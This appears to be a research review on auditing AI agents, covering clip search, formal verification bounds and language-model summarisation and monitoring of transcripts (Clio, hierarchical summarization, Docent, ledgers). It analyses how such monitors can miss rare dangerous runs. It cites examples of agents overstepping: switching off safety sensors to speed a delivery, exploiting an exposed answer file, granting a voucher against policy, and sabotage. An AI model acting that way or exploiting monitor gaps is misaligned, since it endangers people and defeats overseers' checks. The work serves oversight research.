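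Predicates can also describe actions. Amitai and colleagues included the agent's moves in a version for the game Frogger, after noticing that the frog sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason. Someone who asked for every clip in which the warehouse robot accelerates would find variant B's fault, even if they didn't already suspect that it involved people. Asking for clips in which the robot "drives on" wouldn't work for variant A, because nearly the whole library matches.

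An auditor with no suspicion to test may have to search through many queries. The highway menus offer 5 starting lanes, 5 starting positions, 5 final lanes, 6 final positions and 40 conditions on the middle of the clip (counting the option to leave a menu open), which makes 30,000 possible queries. The Frogger menus allow almost 11 billion. The student who correctly identified the trigger made seven queries in about eight minutes. At that rate, trying all 30,000 highway queries would take about 570 hours.

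These totals make the study's triggers seem harder to find than they were. The triggers depended only on the car's lane and position, and there are only 25 combinations of starting lane and position to try. But the number rises quickly if a trigger depends on several conditions. With 20 yes/no predicates, there are 760 triggers that combine two of them and about 496,000 that combine five.

A computer could run the 30,000 highway queries in less than 15 hours, but someone would still have to judge the clips. If the auditor can define the failure well enough for a program to recognise it, the auditor can more easily ask for clips that end in that failure and look at what came before.

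The predicates also limit what an auditor can ask. Participants in the usability study wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars, but the menus didn't include them. In the debugging study, one student first suspected that the fault depended on speed and had no direct way to check. Missing predicates matter less here than in a policy graph, because the clips still show every detail of the scene. The auditor may notice a pattern that no predicate describes, but only if clips that show it appear. If the agent misbehaves in 5% of the clips that match a query, four random clips will all look normal 81% of the time.

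The library of recorded runs also limits what the auditor can see, as the simulated runs did for HIGHLIGHTS. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) note in an earlier version of the paper that the tool can find more clips when the designer records more runs.

An empty result can mean that the agent doesn't behave that way or that the starting condition never came up in the recordings. The missing fallen pole in CAPS's Cartpole graph is ambiguous in the same way. One participant added a final lane to a query to see whether the agent could get there, and the researcher had to explain that the tool only finds existing clips. It would help if the tool also showed how many recorded frames met the starting condition. Finding no clips among 4,000 frames with a person ahead would be much more reassuring than finding none because no frame had a person ahead.

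### Whether explanations help people find failures

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more informative explanations help. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) tested a method that explains a failure by showing how the agent could have avoided it. The method searches for a sequence similar to the agent's last few actions that would have prevented the failure, preferring small changes that also work if conditions vary. In a highway simulation, it found such a sequence for 89% of 247 crashes.

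Sixty non-experts studied ten crashes with explanations, then tried to diagnose nine new ones without help. All the explanations showed which earlier action to change, and one group's also showed what to do instead. That group identified the right action about as often as the other (42.6% and 42.2%), and both rarely found a correction that worked (17.0% and 18.5%). Yet the group with the fuller explanations was significantly more confident and found them more useful. The study had no group without explanations, so it shows only that the extra detail didn't help.

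Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, found a large benefit from showing people generated pictures of the scene an agent would have needed in order to act correctly. They trained an agent to make coffee in a simulated kitchen, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that it struggled. Seventy non-experts watched the agent and tried to identify what had changed. Those who also saw the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the rest. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. The pictures gave direct clues to the failure participants were watching, whereas Gajcin and Dusparic's participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes.

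Both studies showed people an agent that had already failed, but an auditor may first have to recognise that something is wrong. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue one of four goals, one of which was to lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people tried to identify the goals from four kinds of explanation. They answered correctly 53% of the time with the best kind, a video of a similar moment from the agent's training, and 35%, 29% and 23% of the time with the others. Guessing would give 25%. Even with the video, people recognised the agent that was trying to die only 45% of the time. When they saw a map of the parts of the screen that most influenced this agent, they most often thought it was trying to eat dots.

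Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe a more encouraging result from an earlier study of a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. Explanations raised the share of non-experts who identified this flaw from 57% to 90%. To compare methods on equal terms, they propose giving a language model a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, then measuring how well the agent performs after the model tries to repair it. The model could use the method repeatedly, as ASQ-IT's users did, and in a control version it would have no explanation method. They have no results yet, but predict that at least one method will make some repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

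## Abstraction in formal verification: bounds instead of averages

An auditor who searches recorded runs can find only the behaviour in those runs. Formal verification instead starts from a model that lists the states a system can be in and what can happen next in each one, then uses mathematical proof to check whether the system meets a stated requirement. Most models are too large to check in full, so verifiers group states, as a policy graph does, but they keep the extremes of what happens in each group rather than the average. The resulting coarse model can raise false alarms, but it includes every danger in the detailed model, which makes it the main counterexample to the idea that coarseness itself hides danger.

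### A group may do whatever its members may do

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) builds a coarse model by grouping states. The model has a transition from one group to another if at least one state in the first group has a transition to at least one state in the second, regardless of how often that transition happens. Every run of the detailed system therefore has a matching run in the coarse model, so if no coarse run ends in a collision, no detailed run does either. A grouping with this property is called a *sound abstraction*.

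The reverse doesn't hold. For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If a grouping merges green and yellow into "go", then "go" can lead to "go", because green leads to yellow. The coarse model therefore contains a run that stays in "go" forever, and a checker would falsely report that the light might never turn red again.

The guarantee covers requirements about every run, such as "the robot never hits a person". Verifiers usually write these requirements in temporal logic, as ASQ-IT does with its queries. The guarantee doesn't cover claims about what is possible. A coarse model may contain a route to the dock that no real robot could take, so an auditor can't use the model to confirm that the robot can get there.

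### Variant A with bounds

Variant A of the warehouse robot has a 50% chance of a collision on the one step in 10,000 when a person is ahead. An average and a pair of bounds describe it very differently:

| Group | Collision chance per step, averaged by visits | Lowest and highest chance in any member state |
|---|---|---|
| All states together | 0.00005 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Nobody ahead | 0 | exactly 0 |
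| Person ahead | 0.5 | exactly 0.5 |

Even with a single group, the upper bound shows that something may be badly wrong. It would still be 0.5 if the hazard occurred once in a billion steps, whereas averages, including the average mismatch that Abel's algorithm minimises, shrink as the hazard becomes rarer. The bounds also expose variant B, because its chance of accelerating ranges from 0 to 1 across the merged group.

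The bounds don't show how often the robot is in each state. A range of 0 to 0.5 fits both variant A and a robot that is in danger on half of its steps. The problem gets worse over time because the coarse model allows the worst state to occur on every step. Over seven steps, the upper bound on the chance of a collision is 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 99%, while the true figure is about 0.035%.

Splitting on "person ahead" makes the collision chances exact, but the chance of meeting a person still varies within the "nobody ahead" group. Suppose, as before, that all the people are in one zone that accounts for a tenth of the steps, and that encounters are independent. The chance that a person is ahead on the next step then ranges from 0 to 0.001. For a delivery of 200 steps, this gives an upper bound of 9.5%, compared with a true average of 1%. Splitting by zone might not help, because the coarse model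 could still allow the robot to spend the whole delivery in the dangerous zone. To rule that out, the groups would also have to distinguish positions within the zone. A tight bound on a long run can therefore require many more groups than exposing the hazard does.

### Splitting only where an alarm was false

Clarke and colleagues' method starts with a coarse model and adds detail only when a false alarm calls for it:

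1. *Make the first grouping.* Put two states in the same group if no condition in the program or the requirement tells them apart. In one example, two variables can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the only conditions on them are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine combinations then form five groups.
2. *Check the coarse model.* If it meets the requirement, so does the detailed one, and the work is done. Otherwise, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a path of groups that leads to a violation.
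3. *Test the alarm on the detailed model.* Take the real starting states in the first group, find which states in the second group they can reach, and continue along the path. If some real run follows the whole path, the alarm is genuine and the user gets that run.
4. *Split the group where the path breaks.* If no real run can continue, separate the states that real runs reach from those that have a transition to the next group. Then return to step 2.

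Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with 12 states in four groups of three. The alarm is a path through all four groups. In the third group, which contains states 7, 8 and 9, real runs reach only state 9, but only state 7 leads to the fourth group. The alarm is therefore false, and the method splits state 9 from the other two. In a warehouse, the third group might be a loading bay beside a ramp. If only a loaded robot could tip over there, and the robot always arrives empty, the method would split the bay by whether the robot is loaded.

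For requirements whose violations are paths or loops, the process must end with either a proof or a real counterexample, because each false alarm adds a split and the number of states is finite. Finding the smallest split that removes a false alarm is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Clarke and colleagues use a quick approximation that may split more than necessary.

This method sets coarseness differently from all the earlier ones. It merges states unless the difference between them affects the requirement, however common or rare those states are, and it neither fixes the number of groups nor penalizes each one. If battery level has no bearing on collisions, all 100 levels can stay together. The groups suit only that requirement, so a question about running out of power would need different ones.

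The researchers tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor. Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the design from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600, but it still had about 500 registers, and two leading model checkers failed to verify it. The new method found a previously unknown bug after three rounds of refinement.

### Bounds on probabilities

A genuine counterexample proves that a collision can happen, but it doesn't show how likely the collision is. To bound the probability, a verifier must account for two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from the system itself. For instance, the person ahead might stand still or step aside, and the designer may have no probability for either. The second comes from the grouping, because the coarse model doesn't record which state within a group the robot is in.

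In *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006) describe a game in which, on each turn, one player picks a state from the current group, a second player picks one of the options available in that state, and chance then decides the next group. To bound the highest possible probability of a collision, they have the second player always try to cause one. The result is a lower bound on that probability if the first player tries to prevent a collision, and an upper bound if the first player helps cause one. The lowest possible probability has a similar pair of bounds, with the second player trying to avoid a collision.

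In a small example, the researchers calculated the chance of reaching a set of target states:

| | Exact value | Bounds with two players | Bounds if one player makes both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible probability | 0.789 | 0.7 to 0.889 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Highest possible probability | 0.947 | 0.889 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

With one player, the two rows look the same, so nobody can tell whether the wide range comes from the system or from the grouping. With two players, the gap between a pair of bounds measures how much uncertainty the grouping adds. None of the summaries in the earlier sections has such a measure of its own coarseness. In *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) also prove that a finer grouping never widens the bounds, and they use the gap to decide which groups to split.

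The 2006 paper's main test was Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a new device pick its own address on a network. The device occasionally picks an address that is already in use and, if messages get lost, fails to detect the conflict. For a network with eight existing devices and 64 addresses, the detailed model had 838,905 states. The researchers reduced these to 881 groups, mainly by recording only whether an address was free or taken.

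In the worst case, the device ends up with a taken address about once in 78,000 attempts. Random testing would need about 235,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure. The coarse model, with about a thousandth of the states, put the rate between one in 6 million and one in 16,000. The upper bound is about five times the true rate, which is still useful for such a rare failure. However, the researchers chose the groups by hand and had to build the detailed model first. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a tool that avoids building the detailed model by deriving the groups directly from a short description of the system.

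### Bounds for neural-network policies

A neural network has no list of conditions from which to make the first groups, and its inputs are often continuous. MOSAIC, the method in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), therefore uses boxes, each defined by a range for every variable. For each action, it calculates bounds on the network's output over a whole box. If the bounds show that the network always or never chooses the action there, the box needs no further splitting for that action. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half and checks each half. It then works out where each action could lead from anywhere in a box, and calculates an upper bound on the chance of failure.

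Bacci and Parker tested controllers for a pendulum and for Cartpole. Each action had a 20% chance of happening twice by mistake. MOSAIC proved that the pendulum was safe from part of its starting region, but only for seven steps, whereas a training episode could last 1,000. The pendulum analysis took about 50 minutes and produced about 160,000 groups, rising to 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. The Cartpole analysis took about 30 minutes and produced up to 75,000 groups.

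Their later method, in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), handles policies that choose actions at random. Each group has a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action, and the algorithm keeps splitting a group until the widest of these ranges falls below a threshold. The results for a car that has to avoid hitting the one in front, over seven steps, show how much depends on the settings:

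| Shape of groups | Threshold | Reuses earlier groups | Number of groups | Upper bound on collision chance | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | no | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

All four bounds are valid, so the true chance is at most 0.031, and the first bound, 0.62, is at least 20 times the true chance. An auditor who saw only that bound might reject a safe controller. The method guarantees no lower bound, so a high upper bound doesn't show that the controller is dangerous. For a bouncing-ball task, replacing rectangles with octagons reduced the bound from 0.63 to zero, which proved that the policy couldn't fail within 20 steps.

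The figures are high partly because the method bounds the policy and the environment separately. Suppose a robot always brakes for people but drives on 40% of the time in an open aisle. With a threshold of 0.5, both situations can stay in one group. The coarse model then combines "drives on" from the open aisle with "person ahead" from the other situation, and raises a false alarm about the robot driving on when a person is ahead, which it never does.

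(The paper also contains what looks like a misprint in the formula for an action's highest probability. The calculation should combine that action's highest score with the lowest scores of the others, but the printed version uses one minus the lowest scores. This can give a figure below the true probability, so anyone who implemented it as printed would lose the guarantee.)

Even the best of these bounds, 0.031, is far too loose for the warehouse. It is about 90 times variant A's chance of a collision over seven steps, which is about 0.00035. Some methods remove the time limit. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Bacci and colleagues in 2021 introduced the first technique for proving that a neural-network policy keeps a system in a safe region indefinitely. It gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a probability.

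### Training the policy on the groups

In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the groups before training. They divide the state space into a grid and give the network only the system's current cell as input, so it takes the same action throughout a cell. The verifier can then run the network on each cell to get its action there.

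They compared fine, intermediate and coarse grids on four control tasks. For Mountain Car, the fine cells were 1,000 times narrower than the coarse ones in both position and speed. Finer grids produced better controllers for Mountain Car and Cartpole, but made almost no difference for a pendulum. Rewards for a platoon of four cars fluctuated too much for a clear comparison. The researchers then checked one controller per task:

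| Task and requirement | Cells checked | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum stays within 90° of upright | 1,100 | 2 seconds | proved |
| Mountain Car reaches its goal | 1.3 million | 19 minutes | proved |
| Cartpole stays within its limits | 10 million | 4.1 hours | stopped at the limit |
| Platoon has no collisions | 10 million | 6.0 hours | stopped at the limit |

Jin and colleagues describe the last two as partially verified. They found no violation before they stopped, but an unchecked cell could still contain one. The completed proofs also cover only small starting regions. For the pendulum, the initial angle and speed both had to lie between 0 and 0.01.

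Another test on Cartpole used four grids and a limit of one million cells. With the pole allowed to lean by 12°, the three coarser grids all raised alarms and the finest reached the limit. When the researchers allowed about 0.6° more, the two middle grids gave complete proofs, in 13 and 8 minutes, but the coarsest still raised an alarm. The researchers point out that an alarm doesn't prove the controller breaks the requirement, but they tried finer grids instead of testing whether the alarms were genuine, which Clarke and colleagues' method would do.

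The experiment can't isolate the effect of coarseness on verification, because each grid also produced a different controller. An alarm on a coarse grid may be due to a crude check or to a controller that is actually worse.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Verifying a single decision is much easier than verifying a long run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this *step-wise* verification. The user specifies a set of inputs and the actions that are unsafe there, and the verifier checks whether the network ever chooses one of those actions on those inputs. This needs no logs, visit frequencies or model of what happens next. For the warehouse robot, the inputs would be all states with a person ahead, and the unsafe actions would be driving on and accelerating. The check would catch both variants. It works well if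 "person ahead" is a sensor reading, but if the robot relies on a camera, it is hard to write "person ahead" as a range of pixel values.

Newer tools don't stop at the first violation but map the whole region in which a policy acts unsafely. Marzari and colleagues compare several. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP (2025) covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and RF-ProVe, which relies partly on sampling, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On harder tasks, the same two tools covered between 75% and 90%:

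| Task | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 75.5% in 32 seconds | 76.8% in 4.5 seconds |
| Lunar Lander | 75.1% in 85 seconds | 75.6% in 59 seconds |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7% in 656 seconds | 90.1% in 66 seconds |

These maps miss up to a quarter of the unsafe region. An auditor can use them to find faults, but unlike a sound abstraction, they can't show that an unmarked state is safe.

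These tools measure a region's rarity by its volume, not by how often the agent visits it. By volume, the warehouse hazard isn't rare, because a person is ahead in half of the robot's 80 million states. A fault that depends on an exact combination of speed, load and position would be harder to find.

Marzari and colleagues write that the field doesn't yet have standard benchmarks for whole runs. They name the size of the state space as the main obstacle. They also list rare events over long periods as an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overstate them.

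### What the guarantee costs

The bounds from a sound abstraction can be trusted only if the model of the environment is accurate. Bacci and Parker assume that they know exactly how the environment responds to each action. If the model of the warehouse leaves out people, the verifier will prove that the robot never hits a person, which is true in the model but may be false in the real warehouse. Recorded runs don't have this weakness, since a real collision appears in the log whether or not anyone expected it.

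Someone also has to define the unsafe states. The verifier can then find an unforeseen route to a collision, which a query about a suspected trigger can't do. But if the definition covers only collisions, a robot that repeatedly blocks the fire exit will pass verification.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into 100 ranges gives 10,000 cells for two variables, 100 million for four and 100 trillion for seven. A verifier only has to examine the cells that the agent can reach, but the Cartpole and platoon checks, with four and seven variables, still hit the limit of 10 million. Using larger cells reduces their number but widens the bounds.

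The result may also be unreadable. The tightest bound for the cruise-control policy required 16,899 groups, and people struggled to find their place in much smaller policy graphs. Marzari and colleagues report that exact maps of unsafe regions often break into so many pieces that they exhaust the computer's memory and are hard to interpret. An auditor can easily read only the final bound or a counterexample, which could be played as a clip. These don't describe how the agent usually behaves, so they can't replace a policy summary.

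Language-model agents are even harder to verify. Most are built on Transformers, networks that use attention to draw on a long and variable history. Marzari and colleagues list one verifier that can give sound bounds for Transformers, but only for single decisions, and they don't consider it ready for trained policies. They call verifying such agents an open problem.

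## Summaries written by language models

A page of plain text is the easiest summary to read, but its coarseness is the hardest to predict, because no threshold or penalty determines what a language model leaves out. In *SySLLM* ("Synthesized Summary using LLMs"), Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a large language model (LLM) to summarise agents that had learned by trial and error.

### From a log to a page

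The method has four steps:

1. Record the agent for a number of episodes.
2. Turn every observation and action into words with a *captioner*. In the experiments, the captioners followed fixed rules, with captions such as "move forward" for actions.
3. Give the captions to a language model, with a description of the task and instructions to write a concise summary of the policy.
4. Generate ten drafts and choose one. An embedding model converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method picks the draft that is fifth closest to the average. Closer drafts tend to be more general, and more distant ones more specific.

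If a log is too long for the language model, the 2026 version of the method (*From Actions to Words*) splits it into parts, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries.

Any of these steps can lose the warehouse hazard. If the captions don't mention people, the language model's summary can't either, just as a policy graph can't show a distinction that nobody wrote a predicate for. The logs were also short. The log for an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door covered 50 episodes of about 20 steps each. That is about 1,000 steps, and 1,000 independent steps would miss the hazard 90% of the time. For Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, the researchers recorded only five episodes per agent. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that limits on how much text the model can read may prevent it from identifying rare behaviours.

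Even if the hazard is in the captions, the method isn't designed to keep it. *From Actions to Words* describes a good summary as one that covers recurring behaviour, is concise and matches the evidence. A hazard on one step in 10,000 hardly recurs. If only one of the ten drafts mentions it, the method keeps it only if that draft ranks fifth. The chance of that is one in ten if the mention doesn't affect the ranking, and lower if it makes the draft unusual.

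A language model's advantage over the rules in the earlier sections is its general knowledge. Given a description in which a person is ahead and the robot drives on, it may detect the danger without a Q-value, a penalty for collisions or a definition of an unsafe state. It could therefore detect both variant A, which drives on, and variant B, which accelerates.

### What experts and readers made of the text

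Admoni and colleagues checked the summaries by asking six graduate students with experience training such agents to write their own. Each student watched about two minutes of video per agent. The researchers split all the summaries into individual claims and gave one point for a match and half a point for a partial match. On average, the generated summaries covered 84% of the students' claims, and the students accepted 84% of the generated claims.

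The researchers found few invented claims. One was that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in adjacent squares, which all the experts who assessed it rejected. This kind of error is worrying for an auditor because a similar claim that the warehouse robot "checks for people" would be falsely reassuring.

Two minutes of video will seldom show a rare failure, so omitting one didn't lower a summary's score in this test. Including one could even lower the score, because the experts might reject a claim about something they hadn't seen.

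Some fairly common failures are also missing from the claims that *From Actions to Words* reproduces. One agent, which had to open a red door and then a blue one, failed in 12% of episodes, so its 50 recorded episodes should have included about six failures. The claims describe it as opening the doors in the right order and keeping to the task's constraints, with no mention of failure. These are extracts, so the full summary may be more balanced. The claims for the better Crafter agent do include weaknesses, such as inconsistent management of food and health.

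The researchers also recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. After watching a two-minute video of an agent, participants compared its written summary with clips chosen by the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS, and 75.5% preferred the text. They then had to match a summary to one of three short videos. Participants did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. For one agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident.

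None of the tests covered rare failures. The user study used three agents: one with a wide view, one with a narrow view and one that acted at random. Their differences therefore showed in ordinary behaviour.

### Transcripts that nobody has time to read

An agent that is a language model needs no captioner because it already produces a transcript of its messages, commands and results, but the amount of text is a problem. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate that running a benchmark of 100 tasks ten times produces millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

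Suppose the warehouse uses such an agent to manage its orders. In one run in 10,000, the agent switches off the sensors that detect people in an aisle so that a late delivery can get through. The user asked only for a faster delivery. Three systems for reading transcripts would handle this run very differently.

### Clio: grouping similar conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system that the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its language model, Claude. Claude first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Clio converts these answers into embeddings and sorts them into a chosen number of clusters with a standard algorithm, *k-means*. Claude then reads 50 answers from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, and gives the cluster a name. Finally, Clio groups the clusters into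 broader ones.

In an example used to estimate costs, Clio sorts 100,000 conversations into 1,000 clusters, then groups those into 100 and finally ten. The whole analysis costs about $49. Anthropic does not publish the number of clusters it uses in practice, because doing so could reveal how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

For ordinary reports, Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts. This *minimum cluster size* protects privacy, since a very small cluster might identify someone, but it also removes rare behaviour, even when it is dangerous. Anthropic therefore doesn't apply the minimum when it uses Clio for safety, and restricts who can see the results.

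Removing the minimum doesn't solve the problem of the sensors. Among 100,000 runs of the order agent, ten would be dangerous, and they could disappear in several ways:

- **The question.** If Claude summarises what the user asked for, the answer is "speed up a late delivery". It doesn't mention the sensors, so the dangerous runs look like any other urgent order. An auditor would have to ask what the agent did.
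- **The clusters.** Suppose the summaries do mention the sensors. The ten runs might form their own cluster, but k-means doesn't guarantee it. They could instead be scattered among ten clusters of about 100 runs each.
- **The names.** A single dangerous run in a cluster of 100 has a 50% chance of being among the 50 summaries that Claude reads. Even then, the instructions ask for a name that reflects most of the summaries "rather than reflecting only one or two".

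Clio can also have Claude rate how concerning each conversation is, from 1 to 5. These ratings agreed well with human ones (a rank correlation of 0.84), but Tamkin and colleagues then averaged them over each cluster. If 99 runs score 1 and the dangerous run scores 5, the average is 1.04. They left clusters with averages below 1.75 out of their chart to make it easier to read. Sorting clusters by their highest score would rank the one with the dangerous run among the most concerning.

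Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". It works best for finding misuse that nobody could recognise in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but the cluster led investigators to a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed.

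Clusters also exposed gaps in Anthropic's automatic filters. For example, the filters often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Such errors are easier to recognise as a pattern when similar cases are grouped.

The accuracy figures for Clio mostly concern common topics. Clio correctly categorized 94% of about 19,500 artificial conversations in 20 categories, and 84% of a similar set of harmful conversations in 18 categories. The categories averaged roughly 1,000 conversations, so neither test measured what happens to a category with only one conversation.

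In a manual check of 200 real conversations, reviewers judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, but Claude usually kept the more harmful ones. So a language model doesn't necessarily drop the rarest details first. If its instructions or training lead it to prioritize harmful content, it can keep a rare but dangerous detail while leaving out many common ones.

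### Summaries of summaries

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a second Anthropic system, which looks for harm in more depth. Anthropic developed it for the launch of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. The system works in two stages:

1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred. It records what the user seemed to want and anything that happened in the real world.
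2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report on the user's overall activity, rates the possible harm and cites typical interactions for a human reviewer to check.

The second stage can reveal a harmful pattern in pieces that each look harmless. One request to click a button might be a test of a website, but a long series of such requests might come from a *click farm*, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The robot that circled a pillar likewise looked normal at every step.

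The system's instructions list known harms and tell the model to flag any other obvious harm. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover. A search for predefined failures would have missed these attempts, so this is evidence that a language model's general knowledge can help an auditor.

The order agent's dangerous run is more likely to be reported here than in Clio. If the 10,000 runs belong to 50 users, each report covers 200 runs, so the dangerous run has to stand out among only 200. Either stage could still leave it out.

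The first stage appears reliable. Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. Across 10,000 runs, a 2% failure rate would still leave about 200 summaries with serious gaps. If gaps were equally likely in every summary, the one dangerous run would have a 2% chance of being missed. The chance could be higher if the sensor command is one line in a long transcript, or lower if the model is more likely to include details that suggest harm.

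Sumers and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the second stage, which they say is harder to measure. Reviewers read a user's report first. They read the cited interactions and a random sample of others only if the report suggested a violation. This procedure can expose a false alarm, but reviewers would usually not see a dangerous run that the report omitted. The researchers found the reports highly reliable in practice. They also compared the harm ratings with the reviewers' judgements, but did not publish the results.

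If the first stage keeps 98% of dangerous runs and the second keeps half of those (an invented figure), an auditor will read about 49% of them. A third stage that kept half would reduce this to about 25%. The system can avoid the losses in later stages by rating harm in the first, which Sumers and colleagues say is possible. A run flagged there can go straight to a reviewer, whatever the later report leaves out.

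### Searching every transcript

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, can also summarise transcripts, but its search function is more useful for finding rare events. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and a language model looks for it in every transcript. Unlike ASQ-IT's menus, this doesn't require anyone to write predicates in advance.

Meng and colleagues give several examples:

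- On a set of hacking exercises, they searched for tasks solved through unintended shortcuts. Docent found that an agent had read the answer in a file that was left exposed by mistake. After they removed the answer from the file's contents, the agent failed ten times out of ten.
- In simulated airline customer service, a search found two cases in which Claude gave a customer a $100 voucher against the company's policy.
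- They asked whether an agent had ever done anything completely irrelevant to its task. The search returned ten examples in which GPT-4o got stuck and began to write nonsense, including a passage about "chestnut facts".

The last question shows that the user doesn't always need to know what the fault is. An auditor could ask whether the order agent ever changed something its user hadn't mentioned. The search would check the dangerous run on its own, so the other 9,999 runs wouldn't dilute it.

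False alarms could still hide the dangerous run. If the model flags that run but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, the auditor has about 101 transcripts to check, which is far fewer than 10,000 but still a lot of reading. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives. Docent can cluster the search results to save time, but it might put the dangerous run in a large group with a harmless name such as "took extra steps to meet a deadline".

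Searching also has the opposite weakness to Clio, because a model that judges each transcript separately can't recognise a click farm if every click looks innocent. Transluce's newer tools let an auditor combine the two approaches. Its *Analysis Plans* documentation describes how one step can evaluate each transcript independently before another works on the results. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a related tool that writes a report citing every run behind each claim. The citations make the report's claims easier to check, but they don't help an auditor find a run that the report omits.

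### What summaries of transcripts miss

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an organisation could summarise each transcript once and use the summary to check rules that nobody had thought of yet. A language model wrote a factual record of each run, called a *ledger*, without knowing the rules. Another copy then checked each rule against the ledger alone. For comparison, the model also checked the rules against the full transcripts.

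The main test used 900 runs from three benchmarks, and a program worked out the correct answers from the logs. The researchers measured accuracy by the chance that a run which breaks a rule gets a higher suspicion score than one which doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ledgers in this table are prose accounts with a target length of about 1,100 tokens:

| What the rule concerns | Ledger | Full transcript |
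|---|---|---|
| A single forbidden action, in customer service | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| A combination of facts, in office tasks | 0.777 | 0.706 |
| Emails to someone the user never mentioned (one of the rules in the row above) | 0.840 | 0.591 |
| Sabotage while operating a computer (a separate set of 159 runs) | 0.770 | 0.896 |

Across eight sets of rules, the ledger was significantly better than the transcript on four and not significantly different on the others. Giving the model both the ledger and the full log of actions lowered the score for combinations of facts from 0.777 to 0.691, so too much detail can hinder a language model as well as a human reader. The transcripts did contain the evidence, however. When the model first had to list the relevant actions in the transcript, the ledger no longer had a significant advantage.

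Condensing hurt the results for computer use, because the ledgers shortened or left out file contents and command output, which held most of the evidence. Ledgers also did worse, by 0.127, on two rules that depended on what a message said, such as a ban on sharing private information. In another set of runs, some ledgers didn't record whether the user or the agent had taken an action, which caused most of the false alarms on one rule.

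Nagarajan and colleagues also checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The prose ledgers recorded that detail alongside the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for ledgers with seven fixed sections written by the same model. One of the fixed-section ledgers combined ten purchases into one line and left out the amount, so nobody could use it to check a spending limit. The order agent's ledger could similarly record "adjusted aisle settings" without specifying which ones.

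The study didn't test rare violations. In the office tasks, half the runs contained a hidden harmful task, and each rule against a single action was broken in at least 10% of the relevant runs. With the false alarm rate limited to 10%, the ledgers caught 60% of violations that involved a combination of facts, compared with 6% for the same model reading transcripts and 45% for a larger model. But if only one run in 10,000 broke a rule, the same performance could mean about 1,000 false alarms for a 60% chance of catching that run.

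*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested whether short summaries of agents' work helped language models find faults in a benchmark. With the summaries, one model found 66.7% of the known faults, up from 45.8%, but other models improved only slightly, stayed the same or got worse. The summaries helped less than agents' complete programs had on another benchmark, although the comparison isn't exact because the tasks were different.

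Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 44 failed runs by agents that summarised their own earlier work to save space. In one run, the summary listed a payment of $531.00 that didn't match the transactions the agent had received, and the agent used the wrong figure in its final total. An auditor who read only that summary would have found the total consistent with it.

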